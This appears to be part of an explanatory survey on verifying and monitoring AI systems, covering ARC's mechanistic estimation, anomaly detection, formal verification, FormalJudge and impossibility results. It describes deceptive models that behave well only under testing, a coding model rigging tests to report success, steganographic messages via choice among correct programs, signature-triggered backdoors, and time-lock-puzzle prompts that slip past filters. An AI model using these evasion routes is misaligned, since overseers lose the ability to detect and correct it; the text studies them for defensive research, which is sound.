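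This caution makes sense for a model that might behave well only when it recognizes a test, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary function. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) also applies the rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated in 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator can't treat them as correlated in general.

The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation shorter than a list of results. In that case, an estimator can do little better than check as many cases as it has time for. The researchers expect to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

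A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than running it would. The approach would fail on a finished network scrambled this way. The center therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms, using about as much compute as training itself.

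### A result for random networks

The first substantial success was *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). It studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were normally distributed.

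The method passes cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution, from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. For a network with n neurons in each layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, so for a given K the estimates are more accurate in wider networks.

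To reach a mean squared error on the order of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², making it faster by a factor of n, apart from constants. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth whose neurons compute polynomials, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². The guarantee holds on average over random weights.

In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the method needed roughly 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, and in some cases over 100 times less. With two hidden layers, it needed about 1,000 times less. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These figures count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, notes that the method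 often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had seriously tried to make the code fast.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by changing the last layer of neurons so that each output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the method about as much computation as drawing N = 5,695 samples. Sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N, about one in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million, the method's relative error was still under 30%. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability was almost 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

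### Why trained networks are harder

These methods do not yet work on trained networks, which are the ones that need oversight. In a random network, the distribution at each layer is nearly normal, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation from normality. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so the explanation π would have to specify which ones matter.

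An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how badly an estimate can go wrong when it misses structure. A network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. Its second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two results agree. The results always agree, but an estimator that works layer by layer and can't follow the function treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

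Wu and colleagues used their method's estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the estimates are only known to be good for random weights. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center had reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second was trained. It has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, but again for random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator has to use structure, and calls continued failure to find one a huge red flag.

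Unlike a normal distribution, the mix of tasks that programmers send to a coding model has no formula, so its properties have to be learned from data. The center proposes sampling real-world data but not the model's behavior, because gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to its overseers, possibly by fooling them, and nothing has shaped programmers' requests in that way.

David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) questions whether anyone can draw that line. Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, points out that some patterns have to be accepted as facts about the data, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If the estimator can accept those without an explanation, it might also accept that the model always behaves nicely when asked to, and so miss deception. The center replied in 2026 that its plans had changed.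 It now aims to explain everything that is purely computation, and to accept only facts about the data that are as simple as possible. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't qualify. This answer seems reasonable in principle but is untested.

Another researcher at the center thought one of the most serious objections was that approximation errors could be larger than the probabilities being estimated. If all the approximations together introduce an error of one in a million, the estimate can't reliably detect a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion. Computing such probabilities exactly is intractable in general, but the center hopes an estimator would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. A deceptive model that recognizes tests almost perfectly will still occasionally mistake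 a test for a real opportunity, so its probability of catastrophe should be well above that of a benign model.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

An output can satisfy a detector because it is harmless or because the model made it look harmless. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal for telling these cases apart. Researchers would find an explanation of why the model's outputs look good on a set of trusted inputs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for why each new output looks good. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three major challenges: defining what an explanation is, finding one that is specific enough, and checking whether it accounts for a new output.

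Suppose a coding model's changes normally pass the company's tests because the code works, but one change passes because it makes the test program always report success. The test results look the same, but the explanation for the earlier passes doesn't cover this one, so the method would flag it. The engineers wouldn't need to have seen this trick before, or even to understand it, so the method would give an overseer some protection against a model more capable than itself.

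Feng and colleagues tested detectors that flag unfamiliar text. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for unusual causes of a model's output, so in principle it could ignore a harmless conversation in Swahili that the model handled in the normal way. It could still raise many false alarms, because a model might honestly solve a new kind of problem in a new way. The researcher who worried about noise also counted false alarms among the most serious objections to this method.

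This is still more an idea than a technique. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, from the Alignment Research Center, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The center has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all.

### Failures that the detector misses

Without such a method, every estimate in this section counts only the failures that C flags. If C recognizes only one catastrophic output in a thousand, the true rate is a thousand times the estimate, however precise the estimate is. The people or models that mark a test can miss failures in the same way.

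False alarms also limit the estimates. If C wrongly flags one harmless output in 100,000, no model's estimated failure rate can fall much below that, however safe the model is. A deceptive model that fails less often than C raises false alarms would then look much like a benign one.

The Alignment Research Center would build the detector from a weaker, trusted model. The trusted model could spend longer on each action than the stronger model did, question the stronger model about every part of its plan, and run its own experiments. Such a detector can be useful even if it rarely catches catastrophes, because a deceptive model would still trigger it more often than a benign one.

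Training M to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe changes this, because it rewards M equally for avoiding catastrophic actions and for choosing ones that C doesn't recognize. If C never flags some kind of catastrophic action, and M can identify that kind, M could take such an action at every opportunity and have the same estimated risk as a model that never would.

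## Can an overseer be formally proved correct on all inputs?

Formal verification tries to prove that a system has a stated property on every input in some class, which would give an overseer a worst-case guarantee without sampling. Finding such a proof, or certificate, can be extremely hard, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check one. People then have to trust only the checker, not the person or program that found the proof.

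### Covering infinitely many inputs at once

Suppose a tiny code reviewer receives two numbers about each change, x and y. It passes them through a block of two neurons,

u = max(0, x + y) and v = max(0, x − y),

then computes x′ = (u + v)/2 and y′ = (u − v)/2, and flags the change if y′ is above 1. Its engineers want to prove that it flags every change with x between 5 and 6 and y between 2 and 3. There are infinitely many such pairs, so they can't test them all.

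Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here u lies between 7 and 9, and v between 2 and 4. y′ is smallest when u is 7 and v is 4, which gives (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5. That is above 1, so the reviewer flags every change in the region.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. In this region y′ always equals y, so its true minimum is 2. The figure of 1.5 would require x to be 5 in one neuron and 6 in the other, because the method forgets that both neurons received the same x. If the network has more blocks, each taking the last one's x′ and y′ as its inputs, the slack grows:

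| Blocks | True range of the final score | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | −1.5 to 6 |

With two blocks the reviewer still flags every change in the region, but the bound no longer proves it.

If the engineers split the region into four pieces by halving both ranges, and bound each piece separately, the lowest two-block bound is 1.25 and the proof works again. But a small colour image has 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would make 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Modern verifiers therefore also track how neurons depend on shared inputs, and split cases by whether a neuron is on or off. Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be weak for ordinary networks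 but become tight when training rewards tightness.

### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A problem's inclusion in the contest doesn't show that any tool solved it. The largest network classifies images, and some of its problems let only one pixel vary. The vision transformer set, whose networks share their basic design with language models, uses two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy. The guard model that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B is more than 100,000 times as large as either of these.

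Most of the properties are narrow. A typical one is that no change of up to 1/255 in an image's pixel values alters its classification. Others are that a network's plan for a power grid stays close to physical limits, or that a larger input never produces a smaller output. A proof of stability around one known input doesn't show that the verdict there is right, and it doesn't cover inputs further away. For text, it isn't even clear what counts as "nearby". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of changes in wording that preserve meaning. It says the main verification tools work only on small networks so far, but it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes relating language models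 to simpler machines that theorists already understand well.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that a proof about exact real numbers may not apply to a program that rounds them. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, account for rounding, but he considers even small language models far beyond what such tools can verify.

### What should the proof establish?

In 2018 Christiano named two obstacles to verifying a model, complexity and specification. He accepted that proving anything about a model that does interesting computation is very hard, but he didn't think this was clearly fatal, because developers can train the model to be easier to verify and it might satisfy the property by a wide margin. He thought specification was the worse obstacle because nobody knows how to write down what the proof should establish. For example, proving that an overseer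 will "never accept a harmful change" requires a mathematical definition of "harmful".

He suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. If a company trusted a reviewer that took a week over each change, its engineers could train a fast reviewer and try to prove that it never accepts anything the slow one would reject. The slow model would not have to run in daily use. Amplification could supply such models, since a trusted model of one agent gives a trusted model of many copies working together. The first agent would still need a separate guarantee, perhaps one limited to a small range of questions. The proof also would not rule out mistakes that the slow model makes. If the slow reviewer accepts flawed build scripts, the fast one can accept them too and still satisfy the specification.

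Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the problem of specification ruled out verification unless developers combined it with other methods. He agreed that verification could in theory pass a guarantee from one model to another, but expected it to take a great deal of computation, because most techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the computation needed. Shah worried more that a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training, with the ratio getting worse in complex environments. Christiano answered that this needn't happen if the property is easy and the trained skill is hard, and Shah agreed that the obstacle wasn't general.

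The code reviewer can easily achieve soundness alone by rejecting every change. To be complete as well, it must tell good changes from bad ones, which is the hard part. Christiano's reply therefore helps least when an overseer has to be useful as well as safe.

Another of Christiano's ideas needs no written specification. He proposed extending a catastrophe detector to judge impossible inputs as well as real ones, then showing that an adversary free to use impossible inputs still can't cause a catastrophe. The interval bound above also covers impossible inputs, such as an x that is 5 for one neuron and 6 for another. Ruling out failure on this larger set is a stronger claim, but its proof is far shorter than a list of all the real inputs. Christiano found none of these ideas satisfactory on its own.

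### Proving the output and not the model

A company can require a proof that each output is correct instead of proving the model itself correct. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes code that comes with a proof, which a small trusted program checks. The proof has to cover all cases, so a coding model can't pass by exploiting gaps in a test suite. As with an interactive proof, the protection doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

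How much a proof assures depends on the property proved. Suppose a model submits a sorting function with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list has that property. If engineers also require the output to contain the same items as the input, this function fails, but one that sorts correctly and copies the list to an outside server may still pass.

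A deceptive model could pass a message through its choice among several correct programs. Nora Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The model could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes replacing the model with code that can be proved correct. In a toy example, an automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add, generated a Python program that did the same, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If that is right, some tasks would still need an unproved model.

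AI has made proofs much easier to write. In 2026 AI systems settled major open problems in mathematics, some with computer-checked proofs. A mathematical conjecture is already stated precisely, but a company that wants to know whether a change is harmless must first write its own precise statement of what "harmless" means. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis ARIA published in May 2026, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proving scales up, so people will most need to audit those.

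### Letting a model write the specification

*FormalJudge* uses language models to write the specification. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight arriving on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model breaks the request into simple facts to look up, such as the total cost and the check-in date.
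2. Ordinary code reads the facts it can find in structured records, and the model extracts the rest.
3. The system writes the rules in Dafny, for example "total cost ≤ budget" and "if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival".
4. Z3, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic constraints can hold together, checks the rules against the facts.

The $750 cost passes, but 15 March is before 16 March, so the verdict is "unsafe". Z3 proves that this verdict follows from the extracted facts and the written rules. It doesn't prove that the facts or the rules are right, and the proof covers only one run of the agent.

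The example contains a translation error. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the rule also accepts any later date. A booking starting on 20 March would pass with a valid proof.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, these were the average accuracies over seven agents:

| Test | Model judges directly | Model writes Python checks | *FormalJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|
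| Unsafe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Breaking a user's constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceptive reports | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

About a quarter of the verdicts on the first two tests were still wrong, mainly because of the language models' mistakes, since the solver makes no logical errors. "Accuracy" means agreement with a majority vote of three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so it doesn't count errors that those models share.

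The method helped weak judges most in detecting deception, where a 7-billion-parameter model was over 90% accurate at judging agents ten times its size. In another test, agents saw which rules they had broken and tried again, and Claude's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. However, an agent that sees the rules can also learn to satisfy them without doing what the user meant, and the paper acknowledges that an adversary could design agents to do this.

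### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, an approach that seeks guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not just its outputs. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a machine that makes DNA, the world model would relate sequences to disease, and the specification would limit the risk from any sequence the machine makes.

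World models range from black-box simulators learned from data to models that provably follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers have eleven grades, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider the guarantee strong only in the top three, which give a definite bound after a finite amount of work.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality over n steps with probability at least

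(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, that is 37% with ε = 0.1% and 99.9% with ε at one in a million. ε can't be derived from the proof. It has to be estimated by observing the world, so the limits of testing apply again.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes limits on what formal verification can prove about the physical world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used it to rule out certain software bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions. Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

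A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower goals, such as a DNA machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Agustín Martinez Suñe objects that the approach doesn't need a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a permitted probability of harm. Ammann replies that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. It can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value, and a proof based on that limit holds for any temperature below it. She would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge.

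This uses the same logic as interval bounds and has the same weakness. The range from −1.5 to 6 was correct for the three-block network but too wide to prove anything. A world model that allowed for everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's answer could be just as uninformative. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, calls the claim that useful bounds are feasible "risible". He thinks the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, whereas its advocates cite general-purpose AI as the reason it matters. He would rather people analysed the threats directly than moved the difficulty into a world model. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so that others can inspect them.

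The main public programme, run by ARIA, has since moved towards tasks with clearer specifications. Its original plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. According to the 2026 thesis, timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme is moving £18 million from training specialised AI to general proof tools, and will focus first on cybersecurity. One planned demonstration is a provably correct firewall for power grids and water systems.

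### What impossibility results rule out

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* lists incomputability among the reasons why complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. The underlying theorem is Henry Rice's, from the 1950s. He proved that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For any program P, we can build a reviewer that runs P first, accepts every change if P finishes, and otherwise runs forever. This reviewer accepts flawed changes exactly when P finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether a reviewer ever accepts a flawed change could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

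The theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular overseer correct. It applies only when the programs being checked have no limit on time or memory and the verifier must always give an answer. It doesn't cover a neural network that does a fixed amount of computation on inputs of limited length, because someone could in principle check every input. It also doesn't cover a verifier that can answer "don't know", or one that accepts only programs that come with a proof.

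Some results from cryptography apply to networks of fixed design. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a hidden trigger to any model. The altered model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If signatures are unforgeable, someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can't efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. This result doesn't cover examiners who can read the model's weights.

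A stronger version holds even for an examiner who sees the weights and the training data, but only for particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers, so the attack fails if a trusted party supplies them. Where the attack succeeds, no fast, sound verifier can certify the honest models as free of backdoors, because it would reject the altered models and so distinguish them from the honest ones, which the theorem rules out.

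Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a fast filter can block harmful prompts to a slower, more powerful model. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n, where n is the product of two primes. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Take n = 33 = 3 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Without the primes, the solver squares ten times in a row. Someone who knows them can reduce the exponent, 1,024, modulo (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which leaves 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. With large primes and a large t, the slow route can take hours while the shortcut stays fast, and extra processors don't speed up the squaring.

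An attacker locks a harmful instruction with such a puzzle and hides the locked instruction in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the hidden bits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. In the company's case, an outside contributor could hide an instruction in a comment that the faster reviewer approves and the coding model then decodes.

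The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that current models behave this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived. The proof also assumes that harmless prompts are highly varied and that the filter can't access the model's internals while in use. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, or to a system that accepts only a short list of fixed requests. It doesn't cover activation probes either, but they might still miss the instruction. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one that takes longer to run than the model. This version needs only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

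Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on outputs, including filters with more computing time than the model. In their proof, the harm is in a locked message that no efficient filter can read, so the theorem doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognize. The theorems support the claim that no outside filter is reliable for every possible model, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model. A company could still prove its filter adequate for a particular model, but would need to know something about how that model works.
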